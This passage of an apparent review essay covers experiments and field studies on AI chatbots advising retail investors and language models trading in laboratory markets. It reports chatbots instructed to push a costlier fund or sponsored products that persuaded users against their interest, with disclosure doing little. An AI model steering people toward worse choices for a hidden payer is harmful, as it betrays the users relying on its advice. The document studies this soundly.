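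The disclosure was also vague. Investors did not know how large the bonus was or, more importantly, which provider triggered it. Knowing only that the bank had an interest, they could not tell which recommendations to discount. The experiment shows that a general warning fails, but not whether a specific one would work. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), whom Greubel and colleagues cite, tested disclosure in online shopping. Their chatbots persuaded people to pick sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

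Bad chatbot advice misled many investors who would have chosen correctly without it. Most people without advice seem to have picked provider B, which had the lower management fee. B was the right choice for those investing 67 units or more, 88 per cent of whom chose correctly, but the wrong one for those investing less, of whom only 28 per cent chose correctly. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices among the smaller investors to between 74 and 86 per cent. A chatbot promoting the worse fund cut the share among the larger investors from 88 to 48 per cent, even though they scored higher on financial literacy.

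Investors were only slightly less satisfied when the chatbot gave bad advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 3.75 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

The stakes in this experiment were very low. For someone investing all 100 units, choosing the worse fund cost about 2 per cent of the fund's final value, which on average came to 6 pence. No investor's average cost exceeded about 9 pence. Many participants may have accepted the recommendation because checking it wasn't worth the trouble, and people choosing a pension fund have more reason to be careful. But real fee differences often look just as small, and investors overlook them although they add up over decades.

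Greubel and colleagues also tried to explain why the chatbot influenced people more than human advisers did. Investors sent chatbots and humans about the same number of messages, usually just one. Chatbots mentioned fees more often, in 91 per cent of conversations compared with 81 per cent, but differences in argument and style did not account for the gap in influence. The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 9, without telling it whether the adviser was human. Chatbots averaged 6.2 and human advisers 4.7. Controlling for this rating cut the chatbots' lead from 12 percentage points to 2, or to 6 when the analysis also included measures of style.

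The same model wrote the chatbot's messages and graded them, and a model may favour its own way of writing. Ratings from a different company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of what the chatbot wrote from the effect of investors knowing it was a chatbot. Merkle's participants may have followed ChatGPT partly because of its name. Researchers could test this by showing people identical advice under different labels.

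Only 200 investors received advice from professionals, so the comparison with the chatbot is uncertain. The chatbot's lead was 6 points when promoting the better fund, which is weak evidence of a difference, and 4 points when promoting the worse fund, which could easily be chance. On this evidence, a chatbot is at least about as effective as a commissioned professional at selling the worse fund, and it can talk to any number of customers at once.

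### Robo-advisors outside the laboratory

Before chatbots, the main field study of automated advice was *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019), which used data from an investment platform to see how people traded after adopting a robo-advisor. Lambrecht and colleagues report that users became less prone to several common mistakes, including the disposition effect (selling shares that have risen and holding on to those that have fallen) and trend chasing (buying whatever has recently gone up). Users also logged in to their accounts more often, as players did in the default version of the ten-week game. Back, Morana and Spann (2023) confirmed in an experiment that robo-advisors can weaken the disposition effect.

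Later studies found similar improvements. Loos and co-authors (2020) found that investors moved into index funds, diversified more and chased trends less after adopting a robo-advisor, but they also traded more, which incurs fees. Rossi and Utkus (2024) found that users held fewer individual shares and actively managed funds.

The effects of robo-advisors are hard to measure because people choose whether to use them. Someone who has just decided to take saving more seriously may sign up and diversify in the same month, but would have diversified anyway. To reduce this problem, Bianchi and Brière (2026) compared users in a large French employee savings plan with "robo-curious" employees who had looked at the service but not signed up. Users rebalanced more and earned higher returns. The two groups may still have differed, since the robo-curious employees had declined the help.

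Reher and Sokolinski (2024) studied a change that investors did not choose. A bank lowered the minimum balance for its robo-advice, so middle-class customers who previously had too little money to qualify could now join. More of them took part, and their expected returns and diversification improved compared with a control group. In the ten-week game, researchers found no effect of advice on joining, but the control group could join just as easily, whereas the bank's change removed a real barrier.

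### A chatbot linked to real accounts

*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) links investors' conversations with a chatbot to the trades they made afterwards. The data come from Mezzi, a US wealth-management platform that added an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Customers can link accounts from different banks and brokers, so the data cover much of what they own. They include about 70,000 pairs of questions and answers, according to *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026). Gupta supervised Baldinger's doctoral work, and Baldinger was an unpaid contractor for the platform, so neither is a disinterested observer.

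Investors asked about buying an index fund in 3.5 per cent of their questions, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18 per cent of its answers. When the investor hadn't mentioned a particular share, about 90 per cent of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds. Investors acted within ten trading days on 36 per cent of the answers that contained a buy recommendation. Some would have bought the same funds anyway, so this figure is an upper limit on how often the assistant changed a decision.

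Baldinger estimated the assistant's effect with a staggered difference-in-differences design. Investors started using the assistant at different times, so the study compared how their behaviour changed after starting with how it changed over the same months among investors who had not started. Adoption raised the proportion of purchases that went into index funds instead of individual shares by 7.6 percentage points, from about a third. The increase appeared in the month of adoption and was still there nine months later, and investors had shown no upward trend beforehand.

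She also estimated the return loss, the expected return that an investor gives up by being poorly diversified at a given level of risk. It fell by 43 basis points a year, or $430 on a portfolio of $100,000. For the least diversified investors it fell by 101 basis points. Gupta compares the average improvement to the gap between investors with low and high numeracy. These are expected returns, calculated from what people held. A few months of actual returns would be a poor measure, since one good or bad quarter for technology shares could hide the effect.

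Even without a trend before adoption, people may have started using the assistant because they had just decided to buy index funds. A temporary change in the assistant's instructions helps address this problem. In December 2025 the platform rewrote the instruction that the model receives before every question, to encourage it to name specific investments, and in January 2026 it reversed the change. The share of answers with an explicit buy recommendation rose from 18 to 33 per cent and then fell to 6 per cent. The share of purchases going into funds rose by 8 percentage points under the new instruction and fell by 8 when it ended.

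Investors had no part in the change, so their own plans can't explain its timing. The change is the study's best evidence that the recommendations themselves moved people's money. But it came at the turn of the year, when many investors rearrange their holdings for tax reasons, so part of the rise and fall may be seasonal. The episode also shows that a company can shift its customers' purchases by editing a few lines of text that they never see. Here the new text only encouraged specific recommendations, and the model itself leaned towards index funds. The experiment by Greubel and colleagues shows what could happen if a company told its chatbot to promote expensive funds.

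Gupta attributes the assistant's influence to personal detail. The assistant could see each investor's portfolio, and people followed its advice more often when the answer referred to their own holdings. Other personal information, such as the investor's preferences, made no detectable difference. This is a correlation, and investors who ask detailed questions about their portfolios may be more willing to change them. If personal detail does make advice more persuasive, that would help explain why general advice to buy index funds, which finance professors have given for decades, has had much less effect.

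Baldinger's results come from a single platform whose customers had already chosen to bring their accounts together and let software analyse them. Early adopters of a tool may be more open to its advice than people who adopt it later. An ordinary chatbot, which can't see the user's accounts, might also have less influence.

The answers also depend on the question. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several language models for stock recommendations every day and got undiversified portfolios. The models mostly picked large companies that were often in the news and whose shares had recently risen, and the portfolios earned no significant return beyond what such shares usually earn. This seems to contradict Baldinger's findings, but her investors often asked open questions, to which a fund is the natural answer, while Carlin and colleagues asked for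 stocks.

Damm and colleagues found that people phrase their prompts so that the chatbot confirms what they want to believe, and that this works even if the chatbot is unbiased. The chatbot that led more of their participants to invest in stocks also made it easier for them to find support for a poor choice once they had invested.

Investors may learn to ask better questions. HEC Paris describes a study of more than 1.7 million questions about shares on a large Chinese AI platform, in which many users began with broad questions, such as which shares were worth watching, and asked more targeted ones over time. Targeted questions aren't always better, because asking for three reasons to buy a particular share, for example, rules out the advice to buy a fund instead.

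Eric So, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross at MIT built a chatbot meant to correct users' mistaken beliefs about money, and MIT IDE's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* reports that it shows promise. A chatbot that contradicts its users would still have to keep them as customers, and judging by Greubel and colleagues' satisfaction scores, people can hardly tell good advice from bad when they receive it.

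## What happens when many traders receive the same advice

When one of Baldinger's investors followed the chatbot's suggestion and bought an index fund, the purchase was too small to affect the price. If millions of investors follow the same suggestion in the same week, their orders will move the price, and advice that would help one investor acting alone may hurt the group.

No published experiment appears to have given human traders AI forecasts or chatbot advice in some randomly chosen asset markets, given none in others, and compared the prices. The closest one gave algorithmic recommendations to people who played competing firms, so it measured the prices of goods, not shares. The effect of shared advice on financial markets therefore has to be inferred from arithmetic and from experiments that each reproduce only part of the situation.

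Many investors would probably take such advice seriously. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants could buy advice on stock prices from an algorithm, financial experts or their peers before making a forecast. They paid the most for the algorithm's advice and relied on it as heavily as on the experts', although it was no more accurate than the alternatives. The experiment had no market in which their forecasts could affect prices.

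### Errors that do not cancel

Suppose that N traders each estimate what a share is worth, and the price is the average of their estimates. Each estimate contains a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two traders have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error adds up N individual variances and N(N − 1) terms for pairs of traders, and divides the total by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N

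Only the last term shrinks as more traders join.

| Correlation between errors | 10 traders | 100 traders | 1 million traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100σ² | 0.010σ² | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.190σ² | 0.109σ² | 0.100σ² |
| 0.3 | 0.370σ² | 0.307σ² | 0.300σ² |

When the correlation between traders' errors is 0.3, a market of 100 traders is about as accurate as three traders whose errors are independent, and adding a million more traders hardly improves its accuracy.

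A shared advisor creates this kind of correlation even if it makes every trader more accurate. Suppose 100 traders have independent errors and the advisor is as accurate as any one of them. If each trader moves halfway towards the advisor's estimate, the variance of each trader's error falls from σ² to 0.5σ². But the variance of the average error rises from 0.01σ² to about 0.25σ², so the typical error in the price becomes about five times as large. The price would improve only if the advisor's typical error were less than about 17 per cent of a single trader's. Finding better portfolios among advised investors therefore does not show that advice improves prices.

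This example favours the market without advice because it assumes that people make independent mistakes, which they don't in forecasting experiments. In one group in *Can successful forecasters help stabilize asset prices* (Kopányi, Rabanal and colleagues, 2018), the six forecasts typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 units, while the price was about 10 units away from its fundamental value. Nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction, even without an advisor. If the traders' errors already have a correlation of 0.6, moving halfway towards an equally accurate advisor lowers the variance of the average error from 0.60σ² to 0.40σ².

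That improvement requires the advisor's mistakes to be unrelated to the traders' mistakes. Language models learn from what people write about markets, including their excitement about rising shares. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) suggests that this is why models trade much as people do. An advisor with the same biases as its clients would reinforce their errors.

### Forecasts that move the price

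In the example above, the share has a fixed value, and advice only changes how well traders estimate it. In a learning-to-forecast market, advice also affects the price it predicts. The price there is (mean forecast + 3) / 1.05, apart from a small random disturbance, and the fundamental value is 60.

Suppose the last two prices were 65 and 70, and an advisor that extrapolates trends tells all six participants to expect 75. If they all submit 75, the price is 78 / 1.05, or 74.29, so the advisor missed by only 0.71. If it keeps adding the latest price change to the latest price and everyone keeps following, the price passes 80 in the third period of advice and peaks at 81.65 in the fifth. Each price falls slightly short of the forecast, so each rise is smaller than the one before, until the trend reverses. By the thirteenth period the price is below 60. The forecast never misses by more than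 1.1 during this boom and crash, so the advisor would look excellent to anyone judging it by its accuracy.

An advisor that forecasts the fundamental value has the opposite problem. Suppose all six participants forecast 80, which gives a price of 79.05, and some of them switch to the advisor's forecast of 60.

| Participants who switch to 60 | Price | Error of those forecasting 80 | Error of those forecasting 60 |
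|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.87 | 4.13 | 15.87 |
| 2 | 72.70 | 7.30 | 12.70 |
| 3 | 69.52 | 10.48 | 9.52 |
| 4 | 66.35 | 13.65 | 6.35 |

If three of the six participants follow the advisor, half of the overpricing disappears. If only one or two follow it, their forecasts are worse than those of the participants who ignore it. Under the payment rule that Kopányi and colleagues used, an error of 7 or more earned nothing, so the first person to switch would earn nothing while the other five would earn about 65 per cent of the maximum. Good advice of this kind therefore looks good only once many people follow it, whereas the trend-following advisor looks good as soon as everyone uses it.

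These calculations hold people's behaviour fixed. Real participants would change their forecasts as the price moved, and the price might return to 60 sooner or later than the table shows.

### Advisers who compete for followers

Investors can choose whose advice to take, and they tend to choose advisers who have recently been right. Kopányi and colleagues built this into a learning-to-forecast experiment with 174 students in 29 groups of six. The students played advisers to investors, and the weight of each forecast in the price depended on its author's average squared error over the previous three periods:

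weight = exp(−β × average squared error) / sum of the same expression for all six advisers

The number β sets how strongly investors react to accuracy. At β = 0, all six advisers have the same weight. If two advisers have average squared errors of 0.5 and 1.5, the more accurate one has 1.1 times the other's weight at β = 0.1 and 148 times at β = 5. The students knew that accurate advisers attracted more investors, but they didn't know the formula or their own current weight.

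Across all groups, the three versions of the market produced similar prices. The researchers then sorted the groups into stable and unstable ones. Among the unstable groups, prices varied more than twice as much when β was 5 as when all advisers had the same weight (a standard deviation of 11.3 compared with 5.0). In the stable groups, a β of 0.1 reduced average mispricing from 5.0 to 3.2 per cent of the fundamental value, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

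The explanation matches the table above. Advisers who forecast the fundamental value gain influence when the price is near it, because their forecasts are accurate. When the price is far from it, their forecasts are inaccurate, and advisers who extrapolate the trend take over. But the evidence is limited, because the comparison of unstable groups includes only four groups of each kind. The researchers also classified the groups by how their prices had behaved, which the weighting itself may have affected.

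Two typing errors in the experiment show how the effect of a mistake depends on the adviser's influence. In period 36 of one market with β = 0.1, an influential student entered a forecast of 602.8, and the price, which had been settling towards 60, jumped. In a market with β = 5, another student entered 583, but the price was unaffected because that student had almost no weight at the time. Concentrated influence left the market exposed to mistakes by popular advisers, though it protected the market from everyone else's. If most investors use two or three AI providers, a faulty update by one of them could make prices jump in the same way.

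### Sellers with the same algorithm

In *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) gave randomly chosen groups algorithmic recommendations and measured the resulting prices. Participants played firms selling the same product, so the experiment can't produce a bubble, but it shows when people stop following bad advice that their competitors also receive.

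In the first experiment, participants acted as sellers in groups of three, and each named a price between 10 and 100. The seller with the lowest price won the whole market, and the other two earned nothing. Any seller can win by undercutting the others, so in theory prices fall to 10. An algorithm recommended prices around 55 to some of the 107 participants. In one version, all sellers in a group got the same recommendation, and in another, the algorithm drew a separate price for each seller. Participants knew which version they were in, but did not know that the recommendations were far too high for a seller who wanted to win.

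Sellers with individual recommendations set initial prices about 7 units higher than sellers without advice, though the difference was significant only in a one-sided test. Shared recommendations didn't raise initial prices. Over ten periods, prices fell in both advised groups and ended well below the prices of sellers without advice, which stayed at about 33 throughout. Participants rarely asked for more than the algorithm recommended, which suggests that they kept using its number as a ceiling.

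In the second experiment, 129 participants chose quantities instead of prices. The more the three firms in a group produced, the lower the market price. In theory, each firm would produce 24.75 units, but producing 16.5 each would maximize their joint profit. One algorithm recommended the most profitable response to what the other two firms had just produced. Another recommended 8.25 units less, and participants were not told about the reduction. Groups that received the reduced recommendations produced less than the others by the end of the 25 periods and made higher profits.

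The two experiments differed in what happened to people who followed the advice. A seller who followed the high price recommendation lost the market to a cheaper rival, so participants learned to ignore it. In the other experiment, participants who followed the advice to reduce quantities earned more as long as the others did the same, so the bias persisted. A learning-to-forecast market resembles the second case, because it rewards people for agreeing on a wrong price. In a market where people trade shares, advice to keep buying would pay off during a boom, but traders who stopped following it before the crash would earn the most. How quickly advised traders would learn to do so is unknown.

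Participants also reacted more strongly to advice that they believed was individual. Rebholz and colleagues did not test why, and the word "individualized" may itself have suggested better quality. But nearly all the individual price recommendations in the first experiment were far above the predicted price of 10. The algorithm drew them from one distribution centred on 55, so two sellers' recommendations differed by about 11 units on average, which could hide the shared error. If a chatbot words its answer differently for each investor, those differences could also hide an error common to all the answers.

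### Traders who advise each other

In *Advice in the marketplace* (Alevy and Price, 2016), human traders passed on information, including direct advice, to new participants, who then traded in their own market. Share prices in markets with advised traders moved closer to the fundamental value, much as they do when traders gain experience themselves. This happened even when only some of the traders had received advice.

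The mixed markets are the most relevant to AI advice because not every investor will use it. Their results suggest that advised traders can improve prices without being a majority. But the advice in these markets came from people who had learned something about the market. A language model may have broad knowledge of finance but no information about why a particular share is expensive this week.

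Luengo, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Communication in Asset Market Experiments*, let traders talk without any such advantage. They ran 72 markets in China, each with eight people trading for 15 periods. In half of the markets, traders could write anything they liked in a chat window that everyone could see. The researchers used three kinds of share, which differed in how hard it was to work out the value:

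| Share | Fundamental value | Mispricing without chat | Mispricing with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 192 at the end, and dividends that average zero | 192 throughout | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Pays dividends only, as in the 1988 markets | Falls from 360 to 24 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Pays dividends and 192 at the end, while cash earns 12.5 per cent interest | 192 throughout | 1.00 | 0.59 |

Mispricing is again measured by relative absolute deviation. The researchers expected chat to help most with the third share, whose value is hardest to calculate, and it seems to have helped only with that one. The effect is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and with three shares and several measures of mispricing, one such result could easily be luck. The markets also differed in other ways. Trading periods lasted three minutes with chat and two without, and eight of the markets without chat date from 2019,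 four years before the rest.

Luengo and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to sort traders' messages by topic. In markets where the share was heavily overpriced, 7 per cent of messages said it was undervalued, compared with 2.5 per cent where it was slightly overpriced. For the third share, traders in badly mispriced markets talked more about strategy and urged each other on with phrases such as "go go go", while those in markets with less mispricing talked about earning interest and argued over the appropriate price. The optimistic messages may have raised prices, or rising prices may have prompted the messages.

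Earlier experiments with chat also had mixed results. According to Luengo and colleagues, Oechssler and co-authors (2011) found that chat reduced mispricing, Heap and co-authors (2011) found no improvement, and Steiger and Pelster (2020) found bubbles with every form of private communication, the largest when people met face to face. Together with Alevy and Price's result, this suggests that communication improves prices when it spreads knowledge that some traders lack, and has no reliable effect when everyone is equally inexperienced. An AI advisor could have either effect, depending on whether it has better information about the asset's value than its users do.

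### Herding by professionals and by language models

Prices may also go wrong because traders copy each other. Cipriani and Guarino (2009) tested how often 32 finance professionals did this in a sequential trading experiment with a market maker. The asset started at 50, and its value could change to 0 or 100. A white signal pointed to a rise and a blue one to a fall, and each was correct 70 per cent of the time. Before seeing the signal, traders decided what they would do after each colour, so the researchers could identify those who ignored it, for example by choosing to buy in both cases.

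In one version, everyone knows that the value has changed. It then always pays to follow the signal, as in the earlier example with a moving price. In another version, the value changes only 15 per cent of the time. Traders with a signal know when it has changed, but the market maker doesn't, so the price moves too little after each trade and following the crowd can be profitable.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the experiment with four language models in place of the professionals: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The models received the instructions, the price and the earlier trades, and kept a record of their own past decisions.

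| Share of decisions | Professionals | Average of the four models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value has certainly changed** | | | |
| Follow the signal | 46% | 61% | 37% to 98% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 0% to 18% |
| **Value may have changed** | | | |
| Follow the signal | 51% | 97% | 89% to 100% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee conclude that greater reliance on advice from language models may reduce bubbles caused by herding. The table supports a weaker claim. Traders who trade the same way whatever their signal may be trading against the crowd rather than herding. When the value had certainly changed, the professionals traded against the crowd more often than they herded. They herded in only 5 or 6 per cent of decisions, so advice from language models could remove little herding. When the value had certainly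 changed, two of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro, also followed their signals less often than the professionals did, so the models' average of 61 per cent depends on the other two.

The models never herded, and their reasons show that this was partly a mistake. In one round, the earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and passed once, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored these trades. It reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, so it would buy after white and sell after blue. But each purchase by another trader multiplies the odds of a high value by about 2.3, and each sale divides them by the same number, so four purchases and one sale put the odds at about 12 to 1. A blue signal reduces them to about 5 to 1, which makes the asset worth 83, so the profitable choice was to buy after either signal. In the same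 version of the experiment, the professionals herded profitably in 4 per cent of their decisions.

When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to make profitable decisions, the models followed their signals in 19 per cent of decisions instead of 97 per cent, and herded in 47 per cent instead of none. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units. Hansen and Lee regard this guidance as a stand-in for how a financial company would tune a model before using it. If they are right, the models that companies use would herd far more than professionals, at least where herding is profitable.

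A smaller change to the instructions, swapping the signal colours, also affected the models' decisions. When green meant a good signal and red a bad one, the models followed the signal in 99 per cent of decisions. With the colours swapped, they followed it in 51 per cent, and in 25 per cent they made the plain error of buying on bad news or selling on good news. The information was the same in both cases, so a model's apparent rationality can depend on whether the labels match the usual meaning of the colours.

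All four models date from 2024 or early 2025 and were several generations old by the end of 2026. Hansen and Lee (2026) warn that their findings may not hold for later models. A more capable model is more likely to notice that earlier trades contain information, and would then herd without special instructions. The original experiment was also public long before the companies trained these models, so the training data may have included a description of it.

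### Correlated trades without herding

If a hundred investors each ask the same chatbot about a share and all buy it that afternoon, their trades are almost perfectly correlated because they followed the same advice. They have not herded, since none of them saw what the others did. Hansen and Lee do not examine this possibility, but they note that Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have warned that widespread use of similar models could make markets move together.

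A variation on the Cipriani and Guarino experiment shows why the distinction matters. In the original, each trader's signal is drawn independently. Now suppose that all signals come from one advisor, which is correct 70 per cent of the time, and that neither the traders nor the market maker know this. The advisor says the value has risen, and the first three traders buy. The market maker treats the purchases as three separate pieces of evidence and sets the price at

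100 × 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 93.

The traders shared only one piece of evidence, so the asset is worth 70 on average. In the 30 per cent of cases where the advisor is wrong, they pay up to 93 for a worthless asset. Under Hansen and Lee's classification, all these traders behaved rationally because each followed a private signal. A market can therefore show no herding on such a test and still badly misprice the asset.

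Someone who knew that the three purchases came from the same advice would sell at 93 and push the price back down. Professional investors have an incentive to find this out, for example by asking popular chatbots the same questions. The mispricing would then depend on how much money follows the advice and how much is available to trade against it.

Language models' recommendations appear to be correlated. The models in *AI Managed Household Portfolios* mostly picked companies in the news, and also favoured those whose share price was high relative to the accounting value of their assets. If several models follow the news in this way, investors may end up buying the same shares even if they use different chatbots. The models' preference for shares that have recently risen is a form of trend-following, like that of the advisor who forecast 75 after prices of 65 and 70. The recommended portfolios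 earned no significant extra return, so clients who drive up these prices would not earn extra returns for doing so.

Language models also differ less from one another than people do. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) found that their forecasts in laboratory markets varied less than people's, and *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found the same for their trading strategies. Less variation helps if the shared answer is right. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that when language models trade only with each other, some models settle on the fundamental value and others form bubbles.

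Some advice is harmless even if everyone follows it. Baldinger's assistant mostly recommended index funds, which hold the shares of all companies in an index in proportion to their market value. Money flowing into such a fund could raise the market as a whole, but it isn't concentrated in companies in the news. The greatest risk comes from specific recommendations given to clients whose circumstances differ. Ross and Lo found that models respond mainly to stated risk tolerance, which makes this more likely, since a model that ignores a client's age, income and savings has less basis for giving different people different answers.

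## Markets in which language models are the traders

Most evidence on how language models forecast a price that their own forecasts can move comes from markets where every trader is a language model. These markets show how a possible advisor forms its forecasts and whether many copies of it make errors at the same time. They cannot show whether investors would follow a model's advice, because no person makes decisions in them.

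### The calm early markets

In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5 per cent interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, an average of 0.7. After 30 periods the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend equalled the interest on 14 units of cash, so the fundamental value stayed at 14 throughout. In each period the traders submitted their orders at the same time, and a computer chose the price at which the most shares changed hands.

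In one experiment, each market consisted of 20 copies of one model, with three markets for each of six models. Another 19 markets consisted of people, who received matching instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price close to 14, with root mean squared errors of 0.7 and 0.9 units. GPT-3.5 had the largest error of the six models, 5.1 units, and its price rose without crashing. The error for the average price in the human markets was about 21 units. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before correcting, whereas most people traded above it.

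Copies of one model also ended with more similar portfolios than people did, which Henning and colleagues take as a sign of less varied strategies. In three further markets, four copies of each of the six models traded together. The best model, Mistral Large, finished with 690 units on average and the worst, Grok-2, with 669. A trader who never bought or sold would have ended with about 674, so no model gained or lost much by trading. Prices stayed near 14 in two of these markets, but the third had a bubble, although its set-up was the same.

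*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in learning-to-forecast markets with six agents and 50 periods. When higher forecasts lowered the price, people reached the equilibrium of 60 within about ten periods, GPT-4 in ten to fifteen, and GPT-3.5 in about 25. When higher forecasts raised the price, GPT-4 settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced long, slow swings that resembled bubbles. GPT-4 did not converge under either rule when it saw only its most recent answer instead of its last three.

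The researchers described each forecaster's strategy with a simple formula:

forecast = a × last price + b × own last forecast + (1 − a − b) × 60 + c × last price change

The number c measures trend-following. Among people, it averaged 0.67 in markets where higher forecasts raised the price and zero in markets where higher forecasts lowered it. Both models showed the same pattern, and GPT-4's values were close to people's. The models were therefore boundedly rational, meaning that they used workable rules of thumb instead of calculating the best forecast, but they used fewer such rules than people did. In the first type of market, some people extrapolated from the last price and others gradually adjusted their own earlier forecasts, while the estimates for the models were close together.

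In one GPT-3.5 market, an agent's mistake ended the boom. Its forecast fell by 2.5 units while its written explanation predicted a further rise, so an investor would have received opposite advice from the two. The lower forecast was enough to stop the price from rising. The other agents' forecasts then began to drop, although most of their explanations remained optimistic.

### Models that produce bubbles

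A broader set of models gave less reassuring results. *Machine Spirits* recreated the 2008 forecasting experiment by Hommes and co-authors with 15 models, again with six agents and 50 periods. It defined a bubble as a price that stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. Lowering the threshold to 180 or raising it to 420 hardly changed which markets qualified.

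The table shows nine of the models and the original human markets. The prices are averages over all markets of each kind.

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Highest price | Forecasters with a provable bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 430 | 913 | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 425 | 954 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 255 | 919 | 75% |
| People (2008) | 5 of 6 | 204 | 790 | 69% |
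| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 187 | 428 | 40% |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 145 | 810 | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0 of 6 | 76 | 95 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 60 | 66 | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 6 | 61 | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | 60 | 0% |

Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 in every period, and Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5 Mini came very close to doing so. Seven models, including GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1, formed no bubbles but made systematically biased forecasts. Qwen3-14B came closest to people on most measures, but its bubbles peaked in fewer than seven periods, compared with about sixteen in the human markets, and burst more slowly.

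o3's bubbles were unusual because most of its forecasters passed the test for bias. A price can move far from the fundamental value even when every forecast is correct. If the price is 160 and everyone expects 165 next, the price equation gives (165 + 3) / 1.05, which is 160. If everyone then expects 170.25, the next price is 165, as forecast. If this continues, the gap between the price and the fundamental value grows by 5 per cent a period. The researchers tested whether each bubble grew faster than this. Nearly all of Qwen3-14B's bubbles did, but only one of o3's six did.

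Bubbles came mostly from models of middling ability. The researchers ranked the models on mathematics and science tests, and separately showed each one the same gently rising prices to see how steeply it would extend them. Weak models tended to extend the rise cautiously, and the strongest generally calculated the value of 60. Those in between could fit a curve to the prices, and some extended it aggressively. Qwen3-14B formed speculative bubbles in all 20 markets with reasoning switched on and in none of 40 with it off. With reasoning still off but a prompt suggesting quadratic or exponential trends, it formed them in about half of 40 markets. Reasoning thus made this model's market less stable, because the model used it to extrapolate.

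Several of the models' training data probably included descriptions of the experiment, since o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 identified the original study when the researchers showed them the instructions. No model guessed how high the bubbles had gone. Recognising the study is not enough to make a model forecast 60, because o3 recognised it and still formed a bubble every time. But recognition weakens the evidence that a model such as Gemini-3-Flash would find the right price of an unfamiliar asset, especially if it isn't given the dividends and interest rate.

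### The same mixture, different endings

Markets with six copies of one model ended the same way each time, except those with Qwen3-32B. The researchers then put six different models into one market: two that had always formed bubbles (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two that had forecast with a bias but without bubbles (R1-Llama and Gemma), and two that had stayed at or near 60 (Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini). They ran this market 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance element in the models' answers.

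The price formed a bubble in 52 per cent of the 50 runs. In 30 per cent it stayed calm and usually close to 60, and in the remaining 18 per cent it fluctuated without reaching the threshold. In six runs the first 25 periods were fairly quiet and the turbulence came later. Outcomes also varied across the 37 runs with less randomness in the models' answers, although none of these had a late bubble.

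Two of the six models were enough to start a bubble, but they could not have sustained it alone. If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed 660, even if the other four had forecast the upper limit of 1,000. Some prices went well above 660, so Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini or both must have raised their forecasts as prices rose.

To study this change, the researchers placed one of these two models among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend. An agent earned up to 1,300 points a period for a perfect forecast and none for an error of 7 or more, so the switch made sense, because forecasting 60 in a market heading for 900 earns nothing.

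| Sixth agent | Its points per period | Points of the Qwen3-14B agents | Periods from start to peak | Periods until the price halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini-3-Flash estimated what the other agents would forecast and worked out the resulting price, sometimes using the price equation, which was not in its instructions. GPT-5 Mini blended the trend with the fundamental value for longer before it abandoned the fundamental value. Gemini-3-Flash earned more than the agents around it and its bubbles were sharper, while GPT-5 Mini earned less than those around it and slowed the boom.

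The claim that clever adaptation raises volatility therefore rests on one of the two advanced models. Even for that model, the evidence is mainly the shape of the bubbles, because every market with five Qwen3-14B agents had a bubble whichever model joined them. The agents also earned points for accurate forecasts, not trading profits. The more telling result for the question of advice is that neither advanced model kept to the correct value once the other agents had moved away from it.

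### What the instructions change

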